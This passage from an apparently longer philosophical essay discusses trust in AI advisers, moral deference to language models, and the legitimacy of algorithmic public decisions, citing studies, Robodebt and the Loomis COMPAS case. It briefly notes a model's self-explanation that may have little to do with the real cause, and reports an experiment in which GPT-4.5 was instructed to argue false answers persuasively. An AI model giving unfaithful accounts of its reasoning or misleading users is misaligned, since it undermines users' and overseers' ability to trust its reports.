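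A decision-maker's good will matters most in cases their track record doesn't cover. The loan officer might receive an application from a woman who has just spent ten years abroad and has no recent credit history at home. If the officer wants to treat the applicant fairly, she may call and ask for foreign bank statements, though no rule requires it. The bank can't expect the program to do something similar unless its developers have provided for such cases or testers have tried them. But a well-meaning officer can still misread the statements, so her good will adds to the evidence from her track record but can't replace it.

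People also speak of trusting hospitals, courts and central banks, which have no feelings. If this is real trust, then trust doesn't require an emotional bond. The philosopher Katherine Hawley suggested in 2014 that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to keep it. Institutions can take on commitments. A pension fund may pay what it promised forty years earlier, after everyone who made the promise has retired. If it doesn't, its members can reasonably feel betrayed and take it to court.

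The pension fund's members may never know who runs it, which makes it doubtful that trust in an institution is really trust in the people who run it. But the fund still needs people to honour its promises. A lending program has made no promises, and the bank is responsible for what the program does. On Hawley's account, the applicant can trust the bank but only rely on the program. If the program refuses her because nobody tested it on people like her, the bank has let her down.

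A machine might be able to make its own commitments if the law let it own money and pay for its failures, as it lets companies. That arrangement doesn't require neurons or a metabolism. So the distinction between trust and reliance supports a biological difference in kind only if trust needs feelings, as Ryan holds, and only living things can have feelings.

### Fluent answers and the work of checking

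Some critics think that language models do harm even when people have good grounds to rely on them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call this harm Epistemia, in which plausible wording replaces checking and a user feels she knows something without having weighed any evidence. They distinguish it from automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, because they deny that a language model has beliefs that could deserve trust. They say Epistemia persists even when the answers are accurate, since the harm lies in "the structural bypassing of evaluation itself".

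Quattrociocchi and his co-authors give a plausible explanation of why people are vulnerable. Fluent and confident speakers often know what they are talking about, so listeners take fluency and confidence as signs of accuracy. The paper cites a mock trial in which jurors found confident witnesses more credible. A language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong, which makes these signs much less useful.

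But people skip evaluation whenever they consult an expert. A patient who asks a pharmacist whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets doesn't weigh the evidence herself, yet she is better off if the answer is correct. If skipping evaluation were harmful in itself, nearly everything people learn from teachers and encyclopaedias would harm them.

The pharmacist has passed exams, her reference books draw on clinical trials, and she could lose her licence for careless advice. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would say that nothing comparable happens inside a language model. But the patient needs somebody to have checked the advice, and that can happen outside the adviser. Testers could do some of this checking by comparing thousands of the model's answers about drug interactions with a reliable reference.

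Epistemia is more convincing as a warning about what happens over time. Pharmacists who find that a model is nearly always right may come to see checks as pointless and stop looking things up. Fewer of them will then notice its mistakes, and the record that justified relying on it will go out of date. This prediction about people's habits may not hold everywhere. *Tailored to you* (2026) mentions an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when it gave bad reasons, so at least those people were still evaluating the advice.

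Cabitza and Colombo think Quattrociocchi and his co-authors should look for evaluation in the practice of using a model, not in the model itself. They point out that astronomers gain knowledge with a telescope even though it does not perceive as an observer does. The astronomers' conclusions are justified by the whole practice, in which people control how they use the instrument, expose the results to challenge and take responsibility for interpreting them. On this view, the model's lack of beliefs doesn't settle whether a doctor who uses it gains knowledge.

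The early history of the telescope supports them. In 1609, Galileo used one to show Venetian senators ships that they could not see with the naked eye until about two hours later. Anyone could check the instrument by waiting for the ships, but nobody could travel to Jupiter to check the moons he reported the next year. A sceptic called Martin Horky complained that the telescope worked wonderfully on earth but deceived observers when pointed at the sky. He was questioning whether its accuracy with ships extended to planets. Other astronomers answered him by finding the same moons with their own telescopes, before anyone had a complete theory of how the instrument worked.

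A language model differs from a telescope because it also supplies the interpretation. An astronomer has to decide what a point of light is, and a poor lens often produces a visible blur or coloured fringe. The model gives a finished conclusion in good prose, which can make its errors harder to notice. Cabitza and Colombo attribute much of this danger to how designers present the text. They compare two doctors who use the same general-purpose model. One consults it on its own. The other uses it in a system that retrieves passages from an official guideline, keeps them visibly separate from the model's summary, shows where sources conflict and requires the doctor to sign off each claim before it enters the patient's record. The second doctor has far more opportunity to catch an error.

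Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard such additions as partial remedies and warn that they can make answers more persuasive without making anyone responsible for them. Both sides still recommend showing sources, stating uncertainty and requiring human review. To test which side is right about the additions, researchers could give two groups of doctors the same answers, some with deliberate errors, provide the guideline system to only one group, and count the errors each group catches.

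### Whether people take a machine's advice

Experiments on advice began well before language models, and two of the best-known series seem to contradict each other. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) asked people to forecast, among other things, how well business students would do, based on the students' applications. Participants first saw the forecasting performance of a statistical model, a person, both or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. The researchers called this *algorithm aversion*.

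Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found the opposite, which they called *algorithm appreciation*. In one experiment, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. All of them got the same number, but some heard that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

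On average, participants moved their estimates 45% of the way toward advice labelled as an algorithm's, compared with 30% for advice labelled as other people's. For example, someone who first guessed 180 pounds and was advised 160 would move 45% of the way by changing her guess to 171. Professional forecasters relied less on the algorithm's advice than ordinary participants did, and their accuracy suffered.

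The two findings are compatible, because Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. People may expect a machine to be accurate and then judge it harshly when it errs, even though an adviser that is sometimes wrong can still be the best available.

Language models are a different kind of adviser because they can argue for their advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students answer 30 difficult questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, the model was always right for one group, right half the time for another and always wrong for the third. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

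In the fifth conversation, the model argued against an answer the student was unsure of. It persuaded 95 per cent of students in the group for whom it had always been right, 80 per cent in the mixed group and 61 per cent in the group for whom it had always been wrong. Since the students were so unsure, about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. The students had learned something from the model's record, but many still followed it after it had misled them four times in a row. The model was no better at persuading them of true answers than of false ones.

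When Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment without telling students the correct answers, the model's record no longer had an effect. In their summary of four experiments, people without feedback sided with a consistently wrong model 48 per cent of the time and with a consistently right one 38 per cent of the time. With feedback, they sided with the wrong model 21 per cent of the time and the right one 67 per cent. People could not tell good advice from bad by talking to the adviser, as we would expect from the warning about fluent answers.

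These results probably exaggerate the danger in ordinary use, because the model had instructions to persuade and most assistants do not. In another of the experiments, people sided with a language model 83 per cent of the time and with a human adviser 65 per cent of the time. The human advisers were other participants, though, so the comparison doesn't show that people would side with a model over a physicist.

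By the end, students in the first experiment could also tell how often the model had been wrong, but they were much less sure why. Those who had used the consistently wrong model rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale, although the researchers had instructed the model to mislead them. An adviser's record can show that it is unreliable without showing whether anyone behind it means harm, and someone deciding whom to trust needs to know both.

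People's stated trust in a machine may also differ from their behavior. In a study by Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or had no discussion. Participants judged the chatbots more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic, but the advice made no difference to their donations. A bank that surveyed its officers and found high trust in its program would therefore not know from the survey how closely they were following it.

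Officers who work with a lending program would receive less feedback than Jones's students did. A borrower may take years to default, and by then the officer may have left. If the program wrongly refuses someone, the bank may never find out, because a person who didn't get a loan can't show that she would have repaid it. The bank could learn more by approving a small random sample of the applicants its program rejects, though some of those loans would go bad.

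## Deferring to a machine on moral questions

Few moral decisions can be checked as clearly as a loan, where the bank eventually learns whether the borrower repaid. Suppose a woman once promised her father that she would never put him in a care home. He now has dementia and has twice left the gas on, and she works full time. She describes the situation to a language model and books a room in a care home because the model recommends it. Even if this is the right thing to do, her decision may lack something, because it rests on the recommendation of a model that has no feelings, nothing at stake and no share in her family's life.

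### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, argued early on for keeping such decisions away from computers in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). According to Just Tech's article of the same name, he distinguished deciding, a computational activity that can ultimately be programmed, from choosing, which comes from judgment and can take in non-mathematical factors such as emotions. On this view, the woman decides when she compares the price of the home with the price of a carer, and chooses when she settles whether a promise she made when the man was healthy still binds her now that he has forgotten it.

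Weizenbaum's argument can be set out like this:

1. Computers can decide, because a decision is the result of a computation.
2. Some tasks require choice, which draws on compassion and wisdom as well as calculation.
3. People acquire compassion and wisdom by living a human life, and computers cannot live one.
4. We owe the people affected by these tasks a choice by someone who shares that life.
5. So we ought not to give such tasks to computers, even if a computer could reach the same verdicts.

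Premise 3 rests partly on biology, since a human life involves a body that falls ill and ages, though it also involves an upbringing among other people. Premise 4 concerns what people owe each other, and the conclusion depends on it. Better machines would not refute the argument, because Weizenbaum did not deny that they were possible. According to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), he was even willing to consider a computer with some sense of itself "a kind of animal". He still thought that only humans ought to attempt certain acts of thought.

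One of Weizenbaum's own examples shows that having a human body does not prevent people from treating a moral question as a technical one. The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a set of notes on his book, describes a group of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They had compassion and had lived human lives, yet they did not think it enough to oppose the bombing on moral grounds, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. Weizenbaum blamed a habit of mind older than computers. In a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he wrote that computers had merely strengthened existing pressures towards a rationalistic view of society and a mechanistic image of human beings.

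Premise 4 is more convincing for some tasks than for others. The father, if he could understand what was happening, might feel wronged to learn that his daughter had sent him away on a program's advice without thinking about it herself. But a patient who needs a transplant may care only that the hospital allocates organs fairly and saves as many people as it can. Weizenbaum would need to explain which tasks create this obligation and why.

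### Reckoning and judgment

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith drew a similar line in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In the abstract of a talk, the University of Copenhagen's *Reckoning and Judgment*, he defines *reckoning* as the kind of calculative rationality at which computers excel. The University of Toronto, where he taught, reports that by *judgment* he means dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. His argument runs roughly as follows:

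1. A system can reckon well without any concern for the things its symbols represent.
2. Judgment requires commitment to the world, so a judge must care whether its beliefs are true of real things and must take responsibility for acting on them.
3. Present machines have no such commitment.
4. So present machines reckon but do not judge.

None of these premises mentions living tissue. The first half of premise 2 rests on commitment to the world, and the second half on being answerable for what one does. Smith also asks for *dispassionate* thought, so his objection is not that machines lack emotion, as Weizenbaum's partly was. Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* explains that for Smith the barrier is how algorithms engage with the world, and more computing power would not remove it. He applies this to current and proposed forms of AI. To make his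 argument about biology, one would have to add that only a living thing can care about the truth, which is close to what the enactivists claim.

Suppose a neighbour left the gas on, and the daughter blamed her father by mistake. Someone who cared about him would want to find out who did it before moving him. A system that only reckons would accept her statement and work out what follows from it. But a language model might also ask whether she is sure it was him. Smith could reply that asking the question isn't the same as caring about the answer. That would be a claim about what judgment is. The daughter only needs the mistake caught, and a model that asks without caring could do that as well as a person who cares.

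### Moral deference between people

Philosophers were debating moral deference before language models could give advice. Alison Hills (2009) discussed someone who comes to believe that eating meat is wrong because a reliable friend says so, without thinking it through. Hills accepts that this person may know that eating meat is wrong, but argues that they lack moral understanding, which she treats as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in their own words and reach the right conclusion in similar cases.

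If the daughter understands why the care home is right, she can explain that she made the promise to spare her father loneliness and that his present danger matters more. She can also see that the answer would change if a cousin offered to move in with him. With only the model's verdict, she would have to ask again if that happened. Hills also thinks that an act has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right, and a person who merely defers may not understand those reasons.

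Paulina Sliwa (2012) defends moral deference. She points out that people often ask friends what they ought to do, which can be sensible, especially when their own interests might distort their judgment. The daughter is exhausted and would get her evenings back if her father moved out, so she has good reason to doubt her own judgment. Sliwa holds that a person deserves credit for asking a better judge when she wants to do right and knows where she is likely to go wrong.

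Hills and Sliwa could agree that the daughter should ask for advice tonight if her father is in danger. They disagree about whether she has fallen short if she follows the advice without ever understanding the reasons for it. Part of the answer depends on how often she will face such questions. Advice alone is enough for a single decision, but she will have to make dozens more about her father's money, medicine and visitors, and understanding the reasons helps with those.

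She could also take advice without deferring. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish believing something because of who said it from believing it because the reasons offered seem good on reflection. Most of us accept that there are more than four phases of matter because physicists say so. But if a friend points out that you only need a bicycle to ride five flat miles to work, you can see for yourself that an expensive mountain bike is a bad idea. People often believe something for both reasons, and they can accept a good point from someone they do not trust at all.

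### What changes when the adviser is a machine

Hills's objection applies equally to a daughter who defers to a priest. Landes and his co-authors acknowledge that if she weighs the reasons for herself, it hardly matters whether they came from a priest or a model. They think deferring to a language model is especially inappropriate because statistical likelihoods drive its output, without any commitment to truth. But a description of how a model generates words does not establish how reliable its advice is.

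The better objection is that a machine's reliability on moral questions is hard to establish. A hospital can compare a program's chemotherapy doses with what happened to patients, but nobody has an agreed list of correct answers to moral dilemmas. Human advisers pose the same problem, which we partly get around by looking at how they live. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, found that laypeople associate moral experts with a virtuous character. An aunt who nursed her mother for six years has given evidence of her values that a model's fluent paragraph does not provide. Advisers don't need to have shared the experience, though, since celibate priests have advised married couples for centuries, and some of them presumably did it well.

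A model's advice can also change for everyone at once. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous ethical dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. Utilitarian advice recommends whatever produces the most welfare overall, even if that means breaking a promise or harming one person to save several. If the daughter's question divided the two versions in the same way, she could get opposite answers on Monday and Friday, even though nobody had thought of a new argument. If an aunt changed her mind, the daughter could ask her why. The model could also write an explanation if asked, but as with Haiku's account of its addition, the explanation might have little to do with the cause, which could be a decision somebody made during training. The daughter will never meet the person at the developer who could answer for that decision.

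### The case for an artificial adviser

An *artificial moral adviser* is an AI system designed to help people make ethical decisions. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) describes the appeal of a system that would be available at any hour, could predict the consequences of different options better than most people, and would have no emotional ties to anyone involved. Supporters compare it to the *ideal observer* of moral philosophy, an imaginary judge who knows all the relevant facts and favours no one.

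The daughter may value a model's constant availability as much as its impartiality. She can go through the arguments with it repeatedly, at any hour, even after her friends have tired of the subject. It can also draw on far more writing about promises, dementia and care homes than any friend has read. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, Christian Terwiesch, a researcher at the Wharton business school, suggests having a model argue in the style of several different thinkers. The daughter could then hear the best case for keeping the promise and the best case for breaking it.

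Dietrich and colleagues add that people have failed for generations to solve many ethical and political problems. They would rather build machines that make up for our weaknesses than machines that copy us. A decision process unlike ours might then help a machine detect what we tend to miss.

Present models are some way from the ideal observer. They prefer inaction more strongly than people do, and *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that ChatGPT sways users even though its advice is inconsistent. Scientific American mentions earlier studies in which models matched the moral views of non-Western populations less well. Even a perfectly impartial adviser might be wrong about the care home, because it could easily give too little weight to the daughter's promise to one particular old man.

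Some critics therefore want an adviser that would question users and challenge their assumptions without issuing rulings. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes this proposal. Such an adviser would largely meet Hills's objection if users thought about the questions instead of just waiting for a recommendation.

### Whether people weigh the reasons

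Landes and his co-authors ran three experiments on how people respond to moral advice. They used everyday conflicts between self-interest and the interests of others, on the scale of whether to offer a partner the last slice of pizza. In the first experiment, participants read advice written by a language model, but some were told that it came from a human philosopher. Participants rated the adviser as more trustworthy when it was labeled human, yet the advice changed their judgments equally under either label.

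In the second experiment, participants used a real model that the researchers had set up to give either sensible advice or inappropriate, rambling advice. The quality of this advice did not affect how persuasive the model was on later dilemmas. In the third, the model gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, while absurd reasons seemed to make the advice less persuasive.

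Landes and his co-authors conclude that people defer one response at a time, accepting whatever seems good enough. But the first two experiments looked for deference by testing whether the adviser's perceived qualities mattered, and found that they did not, so the case for deference rests on the third. Its result could also arise because the reasons for sharing a pizza are obvious. A bare recommendation may be enough to remind people of them, so that a written list adds nothing. Researchers could test this with dilemmas in which most people would not think of the important considerations unaided.

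In a dissertation, Wolff also found AI advice as persuasive as human advice. When a person and an AI system gave conflicting advice, participants decided based on what the advice said and how helpful it seemed. If this holds generally, people respond to what an adviser writes, but advice that seems helpful can still be wrong.

### Whom people want to decide

People seem much more reluctant when the machine makes the decision itself. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies, most with a few hundred online participants from the United States and Canada. Participants typically read about either a person or a computer making a decision and rated how acceptable that was from 1 to 5.

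| Decision | Person decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole for a prisoner | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

The last row is the most relevant to whether a right verdict is enough. The surgery offered a paralysed boy the chance to recover, with a 5 per cent risk of death. The computer chose to operate, the boy regained control of his body, and participants still found the decision less acceptable than the same decision by a doctor. A bad result can't explain this, although participants may have thought the machine was lucky.

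Bigman and Gray suspected that people object because machines lack a full mind. Participants rated the computers low on *agency*, the capacity to think and plan, and very low on *experience*, the capacity to feel. In most of the studies, both ratings statistically accounted for part of the aversion. This correlation is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the machine, so Bigman and Gray also played participants a recording in which the computer either spoke flatly and described itself as having no emotions, or spoke expressively and claimed to have them. The emotional version raised ratings of experience from 1.14 to 1.95 out of 5, but acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could be chance. Either feeling matters less than the correlations suggest, or participants did not believe the recording. Most probably did not, since their ratings of experience remained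 low. Bigman and Gray also think that an emotional machine may have unsettled people.

Expertise had a larger effect when participants could compare the doctor with the computer. When both succeeded in 75 per cent of cases, 7 per cent of participants chose the computer. But 72 per cent chose the computer when its success rate was 95 per cent and the doctor's was still 75. The other 28 per cent chose the doctor, whose decisions would turn out badly five times as often. When participants rated either the doctor or the computer alone, a success rate of 95 per cent made no detectable difference to their ratings, even though they had read that the average doctor succeeded in 75 per cent of cases.

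Another 100 people could choose the computer, the doctor, or the doctor after advice from the computer. Most (64) wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's advice, while 32 chose the doctor alone and four chose the computer.

### Liking the advice but not the adviser

Since then, several studies have found that people like the moral advice language models write. In 2025, Danica Dillion and her colleagues published two, which The Decoder describes in *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. The first compared a GPT model's moral explanations with those of ordinary participants, and raters slightly preferred the model's. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than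 Appiah's, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

The psychologist Gary Marcus objected in Scientific American that online raters who read quickly may miss why Appiah reached an answer after long thought. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) found that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above human reasoning when they did not know the source. The human answers came from undergraduates, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's advantage to its language. These ratings show that people find the advice good, but they can't show that it is, for the same reason that a moral adviser's reliability is hard to establish.

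Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, measured in one experiment how much people liked the advice and how much they liked the adviser. They showed 642 people dilemmas from Appiah's column, which he and GPT-4, imitating his style, had both answered. One group saw only the dilemmas and, when asked whether they would want advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT, chose the AI in 27.4 per cent of cases. A second group read both answers, knowing who wrote each, and found the AI's more useful in 46.8 per cent of cases. A third group read the same answers without knowing who wrote them and found the AI's more useful in 53.7 per cent.

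The effect of the label is the difference between the last two figures, about 7 percentage points. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the jump from 27.4 to 46.8 per cent is harder to interpret, because they asked the first group whom they would want advice from and the second group which advice was more useful. Someone can consistently want advice from a person and still find the AI's advice more useful.

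People may also doubt that they will keep agreeing with a machine. In four studies with 2,604 participants, Myers and Everett found that people trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones, and trusted both less when the advice was utilitarian. Participants expected machines to be utilitarian. Even when they agreed with an artificial adviser's decision, they expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human adviser. This worry is sensible if machines and humans decide by different processes, but it is a prediction that researchers could test by giving the same people further dilemmas.

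It also explains why someone might accept a machine as adviser but reject it as decider, because people can reject an adviser's bad advice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives wrong advice in 10 cases out of 100. If a doctor catches 6 of the mistakes and wrongly overrules 3 pieces of good advice, 7 errors remain, fewer than the 10 if the model decided alone. If she catches only 2 and wrongly overrules 6, there are 14 errors, which is worse than letting the model decide. The students in Jones and colleagues' study, who could not tell good advice from bad by discussing it with a model, were closer to the doctor in the second case.

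A person who makes a decision can also answer to the people affected, which matters to both Weizenbaum and Smith. The boy's parents could ask the doctor why she risked his life, and she could explain, apologise or lose her job. But if she followed the computer without working through its reasons, she could tell them only that it recommended surgery. The 64 people who wanted a doctor advised by a machine probably imagined one who would think about the advice before acting on it.

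## Public decisions made by machines

The daughter who asked a language model about her father could have ignored its advice. Suppose she now asks her council to help pay for the care home. The council's program scores her father's needs at 58 points, and the minimum to qualify is 60. She can't ignore this result, because the council controls the money. Public authorities can also fine people, take children into care and send offenders to prison. Decisions like these need *legitimacy*, which is whatever gives an authority the right to impose them. A program's decisions may lack legitimacy even if they are usually right.

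### Rule by algorithm

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher uses the word *algocracy* for a system of government in which computer programs organise the information used to make decisions and so limit how people can take part in those decisions. A tax office that lets a program pick whom to audit is already partly algocratic, even if an inspector signs every letter.

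1. Legitimate public decision procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.

He concludes that this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher modeled this argument on David Estlund's work on *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best. Estlund argues that even if we judge public decisions by their results, being better at finding the best results doesn't entitle someone to rule. A procedure must be justifiable to the people under it in terms they can follow, and experts may be unable to explain their reasons that way. Danaher thinks programs are even more likely to fail this test. He treats this as a separate problem from privacy, because a council could collect every fact about the father with his family's consent and still use a program that nobody understands.

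Danaher illustrates premise 2 with an Amazon warehouse. People usually store similar items together. Amazon's program puts each item wherever there is room, which wastes less space, but workers then need the program to find anything, even if they understand why the system is efficient. He fears that public offices will come to depend on programs in the same way as they adopt one useful program after another. Secrecy laws protect many programs, and others use learned rules that nobody wrote. Programs also use each other's output. The council's score might depend partly on a hospital's frailty score, so even an engineer who understood one program could not explain the result.

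Danaher says that people must be able to examine and criticise the factors that produce a decision, although they don't need to follow every line of code. The council therefore couldn't satisfy him just by replying that everyone knows its program finds the people in greatest need.

### Whether good results are enough

Suppose council officers misjudge 150 of every 1,000 applicants and the program misjudges 80. If the council keeps the officers so that people can follow its reasoning, 70 more of every 1,000 applicants get the wrong decision. Someone who thinks authority comes from results would say the council has no right to do this to them.

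Danaher takes such benefits seriously and doesn't want governments to dismantle their programs. He even cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that members of a privileged majority may prefer human officials because they can count on the officials' bias. But he denies that only results matter. An inquiry that treated witnesses cruelly might reach more accurate verdicts but would still be illegitimate.

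The example shows that procedures matter, but not that being hard to understand is the same sort of defect. Cruelty wrongs the witness, but it is less clear who is wronged by a score that is accurate but hard to understand. Danaher argues that a government fails to respect people as equals if it coerces them without letting them examine its grounds. This is a demanding standard, since few citizens could explain how their pension is calculated or how a central bank forecasts inflation. Danaher accepts that we already depend on experts in this way, but he regards this as a compromise that we should probably overcome if we can.

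Appealing to results is also difficult, because somebody has to decide which results are good. Suppose the council's errors divide like this.

| | Wrongly refused | Wrongly accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Program | 70 | 10 | 80 |

If a wrongful refusal is *w* times as bad as a wrongful acceptance, the officers do 50*w* + 100 units of harm and the program does 70*w* + 10. The program therefore does less harm only if *w* is below 4.5, meaning that leaving a man in danger at home is less than four and a half times as bad as paying for someone who could have managed. Residents can argue about that without knowing how the program works. They can therefore participate more than Premise 2 implies, at least when a council publishes its errors and lets people debate them.

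### Explanations owed to the public

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar gives a different reason for demanding explanations. He argues that an authority's right to direct people depends partly on their knowing, or reasonably believing, that it has that right. If a man in ordinary clothes orders a driver out of her car, she has no good reason to obey until he shows identification, even if he really is a police officer. On this view, those who govern owe the public enough information to judge whether they have proper authority and are staying within it.

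According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Lazar considers any use of computers to settle, implement and enforce the norms institutions work by to be a form of governing, including when companies police what people do online. Anyone who governs this way must show that the training data were suitable evidence, that the system is robust, and that it can make the right decisions for the right reasons. The pneumonia program that rated asthma patients as low risk would fail the last condition, even though its predictions matched the records.

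Lazar's duty is easier to meet than the requirement in Danaher's first premise because it is owed to the political community as a whole. Auditors and journalists can examine the program on everyone's behalf, and the council doesn't have to explain every refusal separately. But the daughter might then learn that the program is right about 92 per cent of applicants and still not discover that it counted one gas incident when there were two. Lazar's view is compatible with a further duty to individuals, and the daughter's need to correct a mistake is a good reason to have one.

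### Human officials are opaque too

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. People sometimes explain a choice with reasons they sincerely believe but that did not lead them to it. Judges are not expected to describe the brain processes behind their rulings. The paper still recommends explaining a program's decision, but at the level at which we explain a person's, by saying what the program took into account and to what end.

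In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill responds to the argument that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, so it is a mistake to worry that it should be more transparent. Hill answers that the worry is about AI being opaque in a different way from people, not about the amount of transparency.

We can guess an official's hidden reasons more easily than a program's. If a council officer gives a poor reason for refusing the father, she may have been tired, prejudiced against his neighbourhood, or afraid of exceeding her budget. We share enough of her background to think of these possibilities. A program might have responded to the format of the doctor's letter, which few people would think to check.

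The daughter can also question the officer and tell her about the second gas incident. The officer's stated reason is useful even if it wasn't her real one, because it binds her in later cases. If she says that one incident is too few, she has to accept the next applicant who has had two, and a tribunal can hold her to that. Nobody is bound by a program's printed reasons unless the council adopts them as its own.

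Programs are easier to test than officers. The council can run 10,000 old files twice, changing only the postcode. If 300 decisions change, postcode made the difference in 3 per cent of cases, and the council can learn this without understanding how the program works. An officer who had to judge 10,000 files twice would get bored, remember some of them and guess what her manager was looking for. It therefore makes sense to require different evidence for programs and officers. An owner who forbids such tests on a program removes the main thing that could make up for its strangeness.

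In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend higher standards of transparency for algorithms than for people in some situations. One reason may be that a program repeats its errors for every applicant. But a badly written rule book does the same, so this argument doesn't depend on how machines reason.

### Who answers for a mistake

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. We normally blame a machine's maker or operator for the harm it does because they could have foreseen and prevented it. If a machine forms its own rules from data, its maker can't predict its behaviour and its operator can't control it. The machine isn't the kind of thing we can blame either, so nobody is responsible for the harm.

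One reply is that institutions can decide in advance who will pay. Employers commonly have to compensate the victims of an employee's negligence even if the managers did nothing wrong. A legislature could make the council compensate everyone its program wrongly refuses, which would also give the council a reason to test the program. Officials may not control what a learning program does in a particular case, but they control whether to use it.

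Compensation doesn't settle who was to blame, and sometimes nobody was, as when a patient dies despite careful surgery. It is worse for an institution to blame the wrong person than to blame no one. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone wrongly blamed in this way a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. For example, a clerk who has to approve 90 scores a day may take the blame for an error she had no time to find.

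Officials can also use a program to avoid responsibility even when anyone could understand how it works. From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme, which did not use machine learning, looked for welfare overpayments by spreading people's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, even those when she had no work. The government demanded money from people who owed nothing. In 2023 a royal commission traced the scheme's failures to decisions by particular ministers and officials, who had not been held accountable for them.

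### A prison sentence and a secret score

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. They dropped the charges related to the shooting, but the plea agreement let the judge consider them at sentencing.

The judge also had a report on Loomis from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending from a person's criminal file and an interview. The report rated his risk of offending before trial, of reoffending in general and of reoffending violently on a scale from one to ten, and all three scores were high. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores. ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* reports that Loomis got six years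 in prison.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing on three grounds: he couldn't check whether the score was accurate, because Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret; the score described a group of people and not him; and it took account of his sex. In July 2016 the state's supreme court rejected all three 7–0, with two concurring opinions (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing*, 2016).

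In the full opinion, available on FindLaw as *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the court answers the complaint about secrecy by pointing out that Loomis could see his scores and 21 of the questions and answers behind them. He could confirm, for example, that he had 12 previous arrests. He could correct a wrong answer, but he couldn't see how much each answer counted, so he couldn't tell whether the program had given a correct one too much weight.

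The court allowed judges to consider the scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. A judge doesn't need the score unless it affects the sentence, and in that case it helps or harms the defendant by a method he can't examine.

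The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge had said that it "would have been exactly the same" without the COMPAS score. This was the judge's own account of how he decided, and it can't be tested by having him decide again without having seen the score. Anyone with access to COMPAS, however, could have run it again with one answer changed to see how the score changed.

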